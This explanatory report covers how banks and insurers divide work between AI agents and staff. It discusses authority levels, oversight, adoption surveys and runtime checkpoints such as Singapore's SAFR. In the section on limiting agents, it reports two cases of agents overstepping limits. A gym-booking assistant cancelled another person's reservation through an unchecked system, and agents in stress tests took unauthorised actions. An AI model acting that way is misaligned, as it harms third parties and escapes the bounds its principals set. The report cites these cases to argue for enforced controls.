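# Agentic AI in banking and insurance: how work is divided between AI agents and people

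## What does it mean to route work between AI agents and people?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that plans a series of steps and uses tools to act in other systems, with limited human direction. Banks and insurers have used automated tools for decades, for example to score loan applicants or flag suspicious payments, but most of these produced a result for a person or a fixed program to act on. An agent can itself refund a payment, close a compliance alert or pay a claim. A firm that deploys one therefore has to route work, which means deciding whether each case, or each step of a case, is handled by the agent alone, by the agent with a person's approval, or by a person.

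Suppose a customer tells her bank through its app that she does not recognise a £180 card payment. Her message is a signal, meaning an event that may call for action. Other signals include a missed loan payment and a reported car accident.

The bank could let an agent deal with it alone. The agent looks up the payment, finds that the merchant trades under a different name from the one on her statement, and asks whether she remembers taking out a subscription. If she does not, it blocks the card, orders a new one, opens a dispute and credits the money. No employee sees the case unless something goes wrong later.

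The bank could also have the agent do the same preparation but not issue the refund. An employee then sees the customer's message, the payment history and the proposed refund on one screen, and approves, changes or rejects it. The customer waits longer, and the bank pays for a few minutes of the employee's time.

The agent can also escalate the case, which means passing it to a person. For example, the customer might add that a man from "the security team" phoned her that morning, which looks more like a fraud still under way than a stolen card number. The hand-over is when the person taking the case assumes control, with the record of what the agent has already done.

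A single case can mix all of these. The bank may let the agent block a card, because that is easy to undo, while an employee approves the refund and a fraud specialist calls the customer.

### What counts as an agent

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) distinguishes agents from ordinary language models, which mainly produce text in response to a prompt. An agent interprets a goal, breaks it into tasks, uses outside tools and data, tracks its progress from step to step, and revises its plan with some independence. Three older kinds of software do part of this work, and the disputed payment shows the limits of each.

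A rule-based workflow follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance. For example, it can refund every disputed payment under £25 to customers with no earlier disputes, the same way every time. It cannot handle a message that those steps don't cover.

A scoring model takes in data about a payment or an applicant and returns a number, such as the probability of fraud. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), developers train such models on past transactions or applications with known outcomes, and the model adjusts its internal parameters until it reproduces those outcomes reliably. Even if the number is very accurate, a person or another system has to decide what to do about it.

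A chatbot that only answers questions can explain to a customer how to dispute a payment, but it cannot file the dispute for her. It may first look up the bank's policy and base its explanation on that text, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

Asaad (2026) argues in *Evolution of Financial AI* that an agent is not always the best system for a task, and gives three examples. A gradient-boosted tree (a model that combines many small decision trees) trained on repayment records may outperform a language model at scoring a loan applicant. A retrieval system suits a client's question about a new regulatory disclosure. An agent suits work such as due diligence before an acquisition, where one piece of analysis determines what to look at next. In practice, one system may also contain others. The agent handling the disputed payment might call a scoring model for the fraud probability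 and follow a fixed rule on the largest refund it may give. The agent itself would read the message, choose the order of steps and detect when the plan no longer fits.

The boundary between agents and rule-based workflows is awkward. If a language model sorts a customer's message into one of six categories and ordinary code does everything after that, the system uses a language model and takes actions, but it does not plan. It is therefore not an agent by the definition above, though a firm might well call it one.

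### Four levels of authority

An agent's authority is separate from its capability. Han distinguishes four levels of delegated authority: assist, recommend, act with approval, and act autonomously. His examples come from wealth management, compliance, lending, trading and settlement, but not insurance. *Agentic AI In Insurance*, by the analyst firm Forrester, discusses agents that extract data from claims, agents that triage applications for underwriters (the staff who decide whether to offer cover and at what price), and agents that underwrite by themselves. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, includes the approval of a health insurance claim as an example in its consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). The examples compare as follows.

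| Level | Who decides and who acts | A bank handling a loan application | An insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assist | A person decides and acts; the agent gathers material | Retrieves the applicant's credit data | Extracts the details from a first report of a loss |
| Recommend | A person decides and acts, starting from the agent's proposal | Recommends loan terms | Sorts applications for cover and suggests which ones need an underwriter's attention |
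| Act with approval | A person decides; the agent acts | Issues the terms that a person approved | Pays a health claim once a person has approved it |
| Act alone | The agent decides and acts | Approves, refuses or prices the loan | Accepts or refuses an applicant for cover |

At the two lower levels, the work stays with a person and the agent helps. The two upper levels correspond to the routes in which an agent handles the case, either with approval or alone. A level is best thought of as the most autonomy the firm allows for a type of action. The firm sets it in advance, and routing then decides each case within that limit. For example, a bank may authorise its agent to refund disputed payments alone but still want the customer with the suspicious phone call to reach a person. At every level, including when the agent acts alone, firms can add runtime checks, which test a proposed action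 against rules before the system executes it.

Insurers differ on where to start. Forrester calls extracting data from a first report of a loss a "quick win", because people can review the result and correct mistakes. It says an underwriting agent that decides alone should wait until the insurer's data, integrations, governance and staff are ready. This is an analyst's judgement rather than a measured result, and Forrester offers insurers a tool for choosing such projects. The reasoning also applies to banks, where the choice likewise depends on whether somebody can see an error and undo it.

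Moving up a level also changes what the firm must be able to prove afterwards. An agent that summarises a loan file leaves the decision, and the duty to explain it, with a human lender. If the same agent may refuse the loan, the bank has to show later how the refusal came about. Han calls the possible shortfall the Verifiability Gap and defines it for a single decision as

gap = max(0, verification required − verification available)

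The first quantity, what the standard requires, rises with the authority the agent exercised. The second depends on what the firm kept: a faithful explanation that ties the decision to the inputs and rules behind it, and enough data, policy versions and tool responses to reconstruct the process. If the firm kept more than the standard requires, the gap is zero.

The gap can open even if the bank changes nothing. In an experiment on credit data from FICO, the American scoring company, Han found that a routine model refresh changed one applicant's score by 0.0092, enough to move it across the lending threshold. An auditor who has only the refreshed model cannot reproduce the original refusal. One applicant close to the threshold does not show how often this happens, but the case does show that a bank can give a model more authority while its ability stays the same, and end up with a decision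 the bank cannot defend.

The levels are also less distinct in practice. When an employee accepts every recommendation without reading it, the agent is in effect deciding, whatever the firm's policy calls the arrangement. The Financial Stability Board advises firms to look for people who consistently approve an agent's proposals without changing them.

### Forms of human oversight

Authority levels describe the agent's side of the arrangement. A second vocabulary describes the human side, and the Financial Stability Board sets out the common terms:

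- Human-in-the-loop means that a person approves every decision before it takes effect, which suits cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as the health insurance claim.
- Human-on-the-loop means that a person monitors the system and steps in periodically or when needed, for instance when a chatbot handles routine questions and alerts staff once it detects a frustrated customer.
- Human-in-command means that people decide how much autonomy the system gets, set its guardrails and manage its overall effect, without necessarily looking at single cases.
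- A kill switch lets people halt or restrict the system, either by shutting it down completely or by moving it in stages from autonomous to human operation.

Firms can combine human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command oversight. An agent that must "act with approval" needs a person in the loop, while one that acts alone would normally have a person on the loop. In both cases, a person in command limits the agent's authority, and a kill switch withdraws that authority when things go badly. According to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*, the Board's final guidance of October 2026 also asks firms to define risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval.

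The phrase "human in the loop" deserves some suspicion when a firm uses it about itself. The Board uses it to cover all of the system's decisions, but in looser use it can mean only that an employee is nearby, which may be human-on-the-loop or less.

### How far adoption has gone

The most readily quoted industry-wide survey, by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, collected answers from 352 financial firms (203 fintechs and 149 traditional institutions) between October 2025 and January 2026. It found that 52% were active in agentic AI, which it describes as systems that pursue a goal through autonomous, multi-step sequences of actions. That figure includes the 29% of firms that were still running pilots, while 23% had deployed agents beyond a pilot. Fintechs were more likely to be active than traditional institutions (57% against 45%), but most of that lead was in pilots, since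 25% of fintechs and 23% of traditional institutions had deployed agents.

The sample leans towards small firms, with 37% having fewer than 50 employees and only 5% having more than 50,000. Participation was voluntary, firms assessed themselves, and the Centre warns that those more engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. The Centre also cites a survey by the chipmaker Nvidia in which 42% of institutions were using or assessing agentic AI and 21% had agents in production. The two surveys' deployment figures are close, but this may not mean much because their samples are so different.

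The Bank of England published a newer official survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. The Bank runs the survey with the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK conduct regulator, and 196 respondents took part. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that answered the full survey and describe those firms, not the whole sector. Of those 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents. A further 14% planned to do so within a year, according to *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

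The 52% and 80% figures come from surveys that differ in country, sample and date, so they should not be read as a trend. In the British survey, most agents support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2% of respondents reported agents with broad autonomy, which on a base of 105 would be about two firms. Lewis Silkin reports that, even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. Most of this adoption is therefore at the assist and recommend levels of the four-level scale, and a bank whose agent refunds the disputed £180 on its own would be unusual.

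Insurers look more cautious still, although the evidence is less direct. EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), from the European Union's insurance supervisor, covers 347 insurers and other undertakings in 25 countries. Nearly two-thirds already use generative AI, and most are at the proof-of-concept stage. Generative AI is a wider category than agents, so this figure is not comparable with the 52% or the 80%. RPC's *Generative AI EU Market Survey*, another law firm's summary, reports limited appetite for letting agents act autonomously, particularly in customer-facing work, and that keeping a human in the loop remains a core principle. It also reports that 64% of uses are internal, back-office ones.

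Two surveys of Hong Kong financial firms in the same year found quite different rates of agentic AI adoption. The Securities and Futures Commission, the territory's securities regulator, surveyed 20 large financial groups and their 78 licensed local affiliates in July and August 2026. Thirty percent had adopted agentic AI and another 25% were piloting it, with varying degrees of autonomy and human involvement, according to *代理型AI席捲金融業*, a report by the local news site HK01. A study by the Hong Kong Academy of Finance's research institute, with fieldwork between January and July, found that 13% of financial institutions had adopted it and 56% planned to, according to HK01's *GenAI港金融機構應用比例激增至90%*. The regulator surveyed large groups, which may explain much of the difference. Wording may explain some of the rest, since a firm running a pilot could plausibly say either that it had adopted agents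 or that it planned to.

All of these numbers depend on what respondents mean by "agentic". Forrester complains that people in insurance use the word for everything from summarisation assistants to fully autonomous systems, and even when a questionnaire prints a definition, researchers cannot check which of these a respondent has in mind. The Cambridge survey adds to the doubt, because 53% of firms spend less than $100,000 a year on AI and, as the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance notes, still report high maturity in generative and agentic AI. That budget could well pay for a packaged assistant, but it seems low for agents with access to payment or claims systems, though a small fintech might manage it.

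The headline figures also count firms that say they have agents, so a bank where one team is trying out a coding agent counts the same as a bank whose agents process thousands of disputes a day. The figures don't measure the share of cases that agents finish without a person. According to Lewis Silkin, the ten largest respondents in the British survey accounted for 43% of all reported AI systems and 62% of those that firms rated as highly material. How a few large institutions route their cases therefore probably matters more to customers than the percentage of firms that report having agents.

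## How does a customer's signal become an action?

An agent turns a signal into an action in roughly eight steps. The system captures the signal, identifies the customer and any open case, classifies what the customer wants and how urgent it is, plans the work, retrieves evidence, proposes an action, executes it through a tool (a function in another system, such as "refund this payment"), and confirms that it worked. Firms merge or repeat some of these steps. Each step depends on the previous step's output, and later steps often cannot detect that something is missing.

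Small error rates add up over such a chain. If each of the eight steps were right 97% of the time, independently of the others, and nothing caught the errors, about 78% of cases would be free of mistakes. *InsClaimBench* (2026) measured a decline of this kind for six language models on 3,780 motor, property and health insurance claims. The models made the right payout decision in 74% to 80% of cases, but got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%.

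### From message to refund

The table follows the disputed £180 card payment, including the customer's remark that a man from "the security team" phoned her that morning.

| Step | What goes to the next step | What can get lost | Where a person can enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | The message, its time and channel | A second message, sent by email | Staff take the report by phone |
| Identification | The customer, the account, any open case | Her complaint about the same merchant last week | Staff check her identity if the automatic check fails |
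| Classification | A label such as "dispute", and an urgency | The remark about the phone call | Staff sort messages that fit no label |
| Planning | A list of tasks in order | A fact missing from one agent's instructions | Staff change the plan or take the case |
| Evidence | Payment history, merchant's trading name, refund policy | A payment that arrives after the look-up | An investigator adds what the systems don't hold |
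| Proposal | "Block card, refund £180", with reasons | Doubts, if the reasons shrink to one line | Staff approve, change or reject it |
| Execution | The tool's response | The response, if the connection drops | Staff stop the action or do it by hand |
| Confirmation | The new state of the account | A refund that the agent reports but the ledger lacks | Staff resolve the mismatch |

Many signals don't start with a customer's words. Commonwealth Bank of Australia uses AI to screen an average of 80 million events a day for fraud and scams, including payments, password resets and address changes. The bank's *Our Approach to Adopting AI* (2025) also gives a figure of about 40,000 warnings a day to customers through its app, or about one for every 2,000 events. At this stage, the AI therefore mostly decides that there is no case, and no later reviewer will see the cases it misses.

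Filters on incoming messages can also remove a real signal. Ryt Bank, a digital bank in Malaysia, lets customers make payments by writing to an assistant in ordinary language. *Banking Done Right*, by its builders Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), describes a first agent that blocks unsafe messages before any other agent reads them. It screens for theft and fraud, among other subjects, and a customer reporting a theft may use much the same words as someone planning one. The British bank NatWest has developed an agent that sorts reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that this agent's filters let customers make relevant accusations but reject messages that are not in English. A frightened customer whose first language is not English may well write in that language.

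A classifier can only choose among the labels it has. The published instructions for Ryt's classifier list six labels: payments, past transactions, account details, spending insights, general questions and casual chat. None is for a fraud report or a complaint. If a request is unclear, the classifier asks the customer to clarify. NatWest's agent asks several questions before it chooses between fraud, scam, dispute and "inconclusive". A separate agent looks for signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop, and if it finds any, it directs her to another channel, such as a specialist's phone line.

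In NatWest's tests on about 3,000 simulated customers, the best model classified cases 30.6% more accurately than the older phone-menu system. The improvement was 16% when the bank's experts played the customers. Atreya and colleagues report these gains but not the underlying accuracy, so it is hard to tell how many customers would still reach the wrong team. They describe the agent as deployed, but NatWest Group, in describing its work with the Financial Conduct Authority, said it was still looking to move an agentic system from testing to live use. If that is the same system, the results are still only limited evidence of how well it works for real customers.

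After classification, the orchestrator chooses a route. Microsoft, which built CommBank's contact-centre system with the bank, describes four. A conversational agent answers simple questions, and a retrieval system answers those that need the bank's public content. Regulated matters such as fraud disputes follow fixed steps, while sensitive conversations go to a human specialist. At CommBank, the £180 dispute would therefore probably follow fixed steps rather than a plan the agent made itself. The bank says it resolved 84.6% of self-service messaging conversations within that channel in May 2026, though "resolved" does not necessarily mean that the customer got what she needed.

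Ryt's payment agent turns a customer's message into a proposed payment by extracting five fields: the recipient's name, the bank, the account number or other identifier, the amount and a reference. A validator checks the fields against local banking rules, catching errors such as a zero amount or a bank that does not exist, and the agent asks the customer for anything missing. If a customer writes, "Send RM500 to this officer, he says he'll arrest me if I don't pay today," the five fields would describe a valid payment, but none would record the threat, which is the most important part of the message.

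Ryt's bank systems then check the payment against the customer's balance, transfer limits and money-laundering rules, and the customer must approve, decline or edit it before it goes out. For payments above RM250, Malaysian rules generally require a second proof of identity, such as a fingerprint. Chua and colleagues call this approval step human-in-the-loop, but the human is the customer, and no employee needs to see the payment. The customer can spot a wrong amount but may not know that the recipient is a criminal.

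The builders report more than 50,000 users and about 80,000 transactions a month. They also report invented content in fewer than 1.5% of cases, mostly in answers to general questions. For payments and transfers, the bank tolerates up to 0.5%. If all 80,000 transactions were payments or transfers, that limit would allow 400 errors a month, counted before validation and the customer's own check.

The agent should also confirm that an approved action has taken place. If the connection fails just after a bank's system has issued a refund, an agent that receives no response may try again and pay twice. The agent should look up the account before it retries, and the refund tool should reject a second request with the same reference number. BCG's *The agent is the easy part* gives a similar example from debt collection, where the bank checks a customer's recorded promise to pay against the live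 account before counting it.

Sometimes the proposed action is a rule for future cases. CommBank has an agent that looks for new fraud patterns and drafts rules to detect them, which the bank's fraud analysts review before use (CommBank, 2026). According to the bank, the agent has helped write or update three quarters of its card fraud rules. Approving a rule has a wider effect than approving one customer's refund, because the rule affects every later payment it catches.

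### One agent or several

In the simplest design, one agent handles the whole conversation and calls every tool. Nothing has to pass between agents, so the customer's remark about the phone call is available until the end. But one set of instructions has to cover every kind of case, and the agent that reads messages from strangers also has permission to move money.

The alternative is an orchestrator that splits up the case and gives each part to a specialist agent with few tools. A bank can then test its fraud specialist separately and let it read payments but not refund them. The specialists can share a model. All four of Ryt's agents run on the same in-house model, each with a small set of additional weights trained for its task.

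The orchestrator is the weak point of this design. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) points out that if the orchestrator divides the task badly or picks the wrong specialist, the error affects every agent below it, and those agents generally can't detect it because they don't see the whole task. *OptAgent* (2026), a study of software that runs buildings, paired orchestrators of five sizes with specialists of five sizes. Stronger orchestrators raised accuracy substantially even when the specialists were small, while stronger specialists helped little when the orchestrator was weak.

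The most useful comparisons of the two designs also come from outside finance. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a pair in which one agent plans and the other executes, on tasks in business software. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the pair did 6.8 percentage points better on a platform where many tasks involved linked records, but slightly worse on another. The pair's advantage was modest and appeared mainly with weaker models, and the single agent was consistently the better value.

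*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) helps explain such mixed results. On data-analysis tasks, orchestration raised accuracy by 27.5 points for models that tended to answer before looking anything up. Models that already investigated well gained nothing from it, and lost accuracy on tasks that combined a database with documents and web searches. Extra effort explains only part of the gain, since forcing a single GPT-5.5 agent to act before answering, or to make as many calls as the orchestrated one, recovered only 7% to 37% of it.

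A bank could first count how often its single agent proposes a refund without opening the payment history. If that is rare, specialist agents may add cost but little accuracy. The bank might still use them to separate permissions, but it should then also test the transfers between agents. *A Novel Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Payments Using LLMs* (2026) does this by comparing actual transfers with expected ones, although on a small dataset.

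### A food-spoilage claim at Allianz

Project Nemo, which the insurer Allianz launched in Australia in July 2025, uses seven agents to process small claims for food that spoils in a power cut. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* follows an imaginary customer, Laura, whose home in Adelaide loses power for 20 hours after a storm. She files an online claim for AUD 250 worth of food.

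A planner agent starts and coordinates the workflow, and a cyber agent oversees data security. The coverage agent checks that Laura's policy covers food spoilage in severe weather. The weather agent looks for a weather event that matches her claim, the fraud agent checks for signs of fraud, and the payout agent works out the amount and reports it to the planner. The audit agent then reviews the process and sends a summary of all the agents' decisions to a claims professional, who decides whether to pay. Allianz says Laura's claim reaches the claims professional in less than five minutes.

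The narrow scope makes several steps easier. Laura chooses the type of claim, so the system has little to classify, and the amounts are small. The evidence step looks less certain. A storm over Adelaide does not prove that Laura's street lost power for 20 hours, and Allianz mentions no check with the electricity company. The reviewer also receives a summary of what the agents decided. If the coverage agent misread the policy, the summary could wrongly list Laura as covered, and the reviewer would have to open the policy to find the mistake.

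Allianz says it has cut processing and settlement time by 80%. Its first account puts the old time at four days or more, and the later *For People. For Pets. For Trust* puts it at around seven days and the new time at less than one. A fall from four days to one would be 75%, and from seven to one about 86%, so the figure is plausible on either basis. Allianz Australia (2026) is more cautious, saying a pilot "has the potential to reduce" times by around 80%. None of the three accounts gives the number of claims, the error rate or how often staff reject a proposed payout. Allianz says its dashboards compare the AI's output with actual outcomes, so it presumably has some of these figures. Since the agents finish within minutes, most of the remaining hours are probably spent waiting for the human decision and the payment.

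Nemo's agents are at the "recommend" level of the four-level scale. Allianz states that payout decisions are never automated, and its later account adds that potential rejections go to experienced claims handlers. Allianz is less cautious with German pet insurance, where software reads invoices, checks them against the policy and passes uncertain cases to staff. In 2025, that system processed 49.7% of claims with no person involved. It seems technically simpler than Nemo's seven cooperating agents, but it has more authority. Allianz describes its AI oversight in general as human-in-the-loop, by which it means that people monitor a system and can intervene, but the Financial Stability Board's term for this is human-on-the-loop.

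### A money-laundering alert

*Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (Axelsen, Licht and Damsgaard, 2025) describes a counterpart for banking, although the team built it with a Danish fintech that was applying for a crypto licence. The signal is an alert that fixed rules raise in a database. An orchestrating agent receives it and calls an investigation agent, which draws on risk scores and stored results from earlier analyses. The system then assembles a case file and drafts a suspicious transaction report, which firms send to the national financial intelligence unit. The team concluded that fixed checks should run before the language model, which should handle explanation and case assembly.

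In a test on 816,227 trades of game-related digital collectibles on the marketplace OpenSea, the prototype produced more than three million alerts, because one trade can trigger separate alerts for the transaction, the buyer and the seller.

One sample case file concerns a new buyer who traded back and forth with the same seller for 30 days, at $60 to $65 each time. The amounts were below the threshold for identity checks, and the pattern suggested wash trading, in which connected parties trade with each other to fake demand. The file names both accounts, reports no sanctions problem and recommends further monitoring. It scores the new-account alert 10 and the whole case 70. It attributes the total to behaviour and account activity but doesn't show the calculation, so a compliance officer would need the underlying log to see where the other 60 points came from.

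Axelsen and colleagues chose not to involve a person in every decision. In their prototype, agents pass exceptions to people, whereas at Nemo a person decides on each payout. The prototype escalated few cases at the risk threshold they used, and they expect firms will have to keep discussing such thresholds with regulators.

The evidence for the design is still thin. Compliance staff judged whether the reports were useful, but the evaluation did not focus on detection accuracy, and regulators had not formally accepted the system. The estimated time saving of more than 98% may be too high, because it compares less than a minute of computing with an industry average of 1.98 hours per report. To save that much time, an officer would have to read, check and approve each report within about two and a half minutes.

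### What a good hand-over record contains

When a person takes over from an agent, the record should let them continue without repeating the agent's work or trusting it blindly. CommBank's system transfers the full context of the conversation with a summary. Axelsen and colleagues log each agent's actions, hand-overs and reasons, and Han's account of verifiability also includes tool responses and policy versions. A record that combines these might look like the following, filled in for the £180 payment.

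| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Reason for the hand-over, and urgency | Possible fraud under way; call the customer now |
| The customer's own words, and how the bank identified her | Full chat; fingerprint login to the app |
| Evidence, with source and time | £180 card payment, from the card system at 11:42 |
| Actions taken, and each system's response | Card blocked at 11:44, confirmed; new card ordered, no response yet |
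| What the agent told the customer | "Your card is blocked and a specialist will call you today" |
| Proposed next step, with reasons | Look for transfers to new recipients before refunding, because the caller may have her login details |
| Open questions | Did she give the caller a security code? |
| Versions in force | Model, instructions and refund policy |

The list of actions should include failures and unfinished steps. Otherwise the fraud specialist may assume the new card is on its way, or order a second one. The specialist also needs to know about the promised call, because the customer will expect the bank to make it.

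The record needs to start with a short summary, because a specialist with a caller on the line can't read a long log. It also needs to include the original messages and system responses, because summaries can be wrong. NatWest's experts rated, yes or no, whether the agent's closing summary was faithful to the conversation. The bank reports only that the results exceeded a threshold of 75% to 80%, so up to one summary in four may have been unfaithful. Ideally, each statement in the summary would link to the message or system response it is based on.

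The system should write the record as the case proceeds. If an agent explains an action only afterwards, it may give a plausible reason that played no part in the choice. The bank also has to decide how long to keep the record. Ryt discards the customer's messages, the extracted fields and the model's decisions when a session ends, which protects privacy and leaves less for an attacker to steal. But if a customer later complains that the assistant misread her request, the bank may have a record of the payment but not the messages that led to it.

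## How is compliance kept involved at each step?

Compliance staff make sure a firm follows the law and its own policies. They have usually checked an automated system before it goes live and again later by reviewing samples of its work. This works reasonably well when the system only makes recommendations, because an employee still has to act on them. But if an agent can issue refunds itself, the money may be gone before compliance staff review the decision.

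Suppose an agent issues 400 refunds a day, and 2% are wrong because it misreads one clause of the refund policy. If compliance reviews the refunds after 22 working days, the bank will already have paid 176 wrong ones. A random sample of 50 refunds would contain one wrong refund on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

Finding a wrong payment after it has gone out doesn't bring the money back. A customer may have spent a mistaken refund, and a criminal will often have moved a fraudulent payment to another account. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, a private comment on the Financial Stability Board's draft, welcomes the Board's recognition that firms may be unable to remedy an agent's errors and that people can't monitor every decision in real time. Later review can still find patterns across many cases, but a bank that wants to stop a wrong payment needs a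 runtime check before the money goes out.

### The SAFR framework

The most detailed public proposal for such checks in finance is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a 22-page white paper published on 3 July 2026 by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. MAS developed it with eight companies, which PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* lists as Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa.

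SAFR is not regulatory guidance. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that SAFR sets no supervisory expectations and does not indicate what future guidance will contain. Firms that want to use it have to build or buy its parts. MAS is preparing separate guidelines on AI risk, which cover agents.

According to Boksic (2026), in *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle*, the SAFR paper starts from three gaps in existing controls. Firms test models before deployment and audit them afterwards, but nothing checks an action just before it happens. When a system does escalate a case, the employee may receive only an email or a dashboard flag, with no deadline and no record of the response. And each firm has built its own safeguards, which don't work with those of other firms. Boksic wrote the article for Treblle, which sells software for monitoring requests between computer systems, and argues that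 firms need such monitoring before SAFR can work.

SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the checkpoint's four components: agent identity, a controls repository, a disposition engine and an audit log. They share a structured record called the governance envelope, which contains the agent's intended action, the reason for it and the supporting evidence.

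### A supplier payment, step by step

In one of the paper's use cases, treasury operations, agents carry out a company's routine transactions within preset limits. Suppose a furniture importer in Singapore gives an agent a mandate to pay approved suppliers' invoices through the importer's bank, up to S$50,000 each, until 31 December. A timber supplier then sends an invoice for S$18,000.

The agent first fills in the governance envelope with the action (pay S$18,000 to the supplier's account), the reason (the invoice is due on Friday) and the steps it has taken so far. These include the tools it called, the data it retrieved and the checks it made, such as matching the invoice to a purchase order.

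The checkpoint then verifies the agent's identity against a registry. It does this before any other check because the mandate that applies depends on which agent made the request.

Next, the system retrieves the relevant rules from the controls repository. These can come from regulation, the bank's policies, the product's terms and the customer's mandate. For this payment, they might include a sanctions check, a rule about new payees, the account's daily limit and the company's S$50,000 cap.

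Boksic reports that SAFR distinguishes generic controls, such as spending limits, from AI-specific ones, such as checks on whether the evidence is good enough. A spending limit gives a clear yes or no, but an evidence check often gives a probability, so the bank has to choose a cut-off and accept that some answers will be wrong.

The disposition engine checks the payment against these controls and assigns one of four outcomes. The table shows how the outcome might change with the amount, the payee or the mandate. The thresholds are invented, since each institution has to set its own.

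| What changes | Proposed payment | Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | S$18,000 to the supplier's usual account | Auto-execute | The bank pays without review |
| Amount | S$44,000 to the same account, more than twice any earlier payment to this supplier | Observe | The bank pays, and the system flags the payment for monitoring |
| Payee | S$18,000 to a new account number printed on the invoice | Escalate | The payment waits while an employee phones the supplier on the number already on file |
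| Mandate | S$18,000 to the usual account on 4 January, after the mandate has expired | Deny | The bank refuses the payment, and the company must renew the mandate |

Whether a request is escalated or denied should depend on whether the reviewer has the authority to approve it. A bank employee can confirm a supplier's new account number, but can't extend a mandate that only the company can give. If the bank escalated expired mandates to its own staff, it would invite them to approve something outside their authority.

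"Observe" is the weakest of the four outcomes for a payment because the money leaves before anyone reviews it. The checkpoint was supposed to replace this kind of after-the-event review. SAFR gives five factors for calibrating the engine: whether the firm can reverse the action, how much money is at stake, how badly an error would affect the customer, how sensitive the matter is in regulatory terms, and how unusual the action is. A cautious bank could decide that S$44,000 is too much to send without prior human review and escalate the payment instead. "Observe" seems better suited to actions the firm can undo, such as moving money between two accounts of the same company.

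An escalated payment also needs a deadline and a default action for when it passes. If nobody at the bank responds by Friday, for example, holding the payment would normally be safer than sending it, although the company may then owe the supplier a late fee.

Finally, the audit log records the envelope, the mandate, the rules applied, the outcome and its basis, and how long each stage took. It records refusals as well as payments. The log is append-only (the system can add entries but not change old ones) and tamper-evident (any alteration can be detected). A common way to make a log tamper-evident is to store in each entry a short code computed from the previous entry. If someone changes an entry, it no longer matches the code stored in the next one.

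A firm can connect its agents to the checkpoint in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. With native integration, the agent produces the governance record before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the requests an existing agent sends to other systems. A gateway is easier to add to an agent bought from a vendor, but it may capture only the payment request and not the reasons for it. Native integration captures the reasons, but the bank then depends on the agent's own account of them. A bank with enough resources could use both and compare them.

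The paper includes examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, OCBC and Bank of Singapore, and Manulife. Rajah & Tann Asia links these use cases to faster and more consistent work, but gives no error rates or counts of blocked payments. For now, SAFR is best read as a careful design that several large firms have tried, but there are no public results on how many bad payments it stops.

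### Limiting what the agent can do

A checkpoint has fewer harmful actions to catch if the agent can't attempt most of them. Under the principle of least privilege, each agent gets only the tools and data its task requires. The agent that pays the furniture importer's suppliers needs to read invoices and request payments from one account, but it doesn't need to add suppliers, change their bank details or see the payroll. In its January 2026 framework for agentic AI, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends setting these limits at the planning stage.

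The system that carries out the action has to enforce these limits, because instructions to the agent are not enough. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a case outside finance in which a man in Melbourne asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation, so it cancelled the place of the person ahead of him. He moved from fourth to third, and the agent couldn't undo the cancellation. The equivalent in a bank would be a transfer limit that the app displays but the payment system doesn't enforce.

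The same commentary cites safety evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 122 runs. These were stress tests, so the rate is a poor guide to ordinary use, but the results suggest that banks shouldn't rely on agents to stay within their instructions.

*Faramesh* (2026), a technical proposal for agents in general, requires every action to pass a check at an authorisation boundary between the agent and the systems it acts on. The boundary first converts each action into a standard form, so that "18,000 SGD" and "S$18,000.00" count as the same amount. It then guarantees that the same action, under the same policy and circumstances, always gets the same answer, so a decision can be replayed later. This is harder with SAFR's probabilistic controls. A bank could therefore let only fixed rules approve a payment, and use the probabilistic checks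 only to hold or refuse one.

#### Who is asking?

Each agent also needs its own identity, separate from those of employees and other agents. If the payment agent uses an employee's login, the bank can't give the agent narrower permissions than the employee or tell afterwards which of them sent the money. Boksic adds that a registry doesn't help if an agent and a developer testing the same system look identical in the logs. Treblle claims that 47% of APIs, the interfaces programs use to communicate, process requests without authentication. The figure isn't specific to banks and supports the company's sales pitch, but even a much lower rate would be a problem for a system that moves money.

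The problem is harder when the agent belongs to the customer. Some people already give their agents their bank login details. MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, advised against this in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*. The bank can't tell whether the customer has fully authorised the agent or whether the agent is following her instructions, and it is unclear who is responsible if the agent makes a mistake. The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* reports that JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked or restricted such agents.

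MAS plans a "know your agent" protocol to deal with this. It would let the bank identify the agent and learn whom it represents, what authority and mandate it has, where it comes from and how reliable it is. The bank could then decide what the agent may do and give it a separate, secure channel. In a planned trial of corporate treasury agents, the company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would set the controls and the terms for accepting each instruction, according to The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*.

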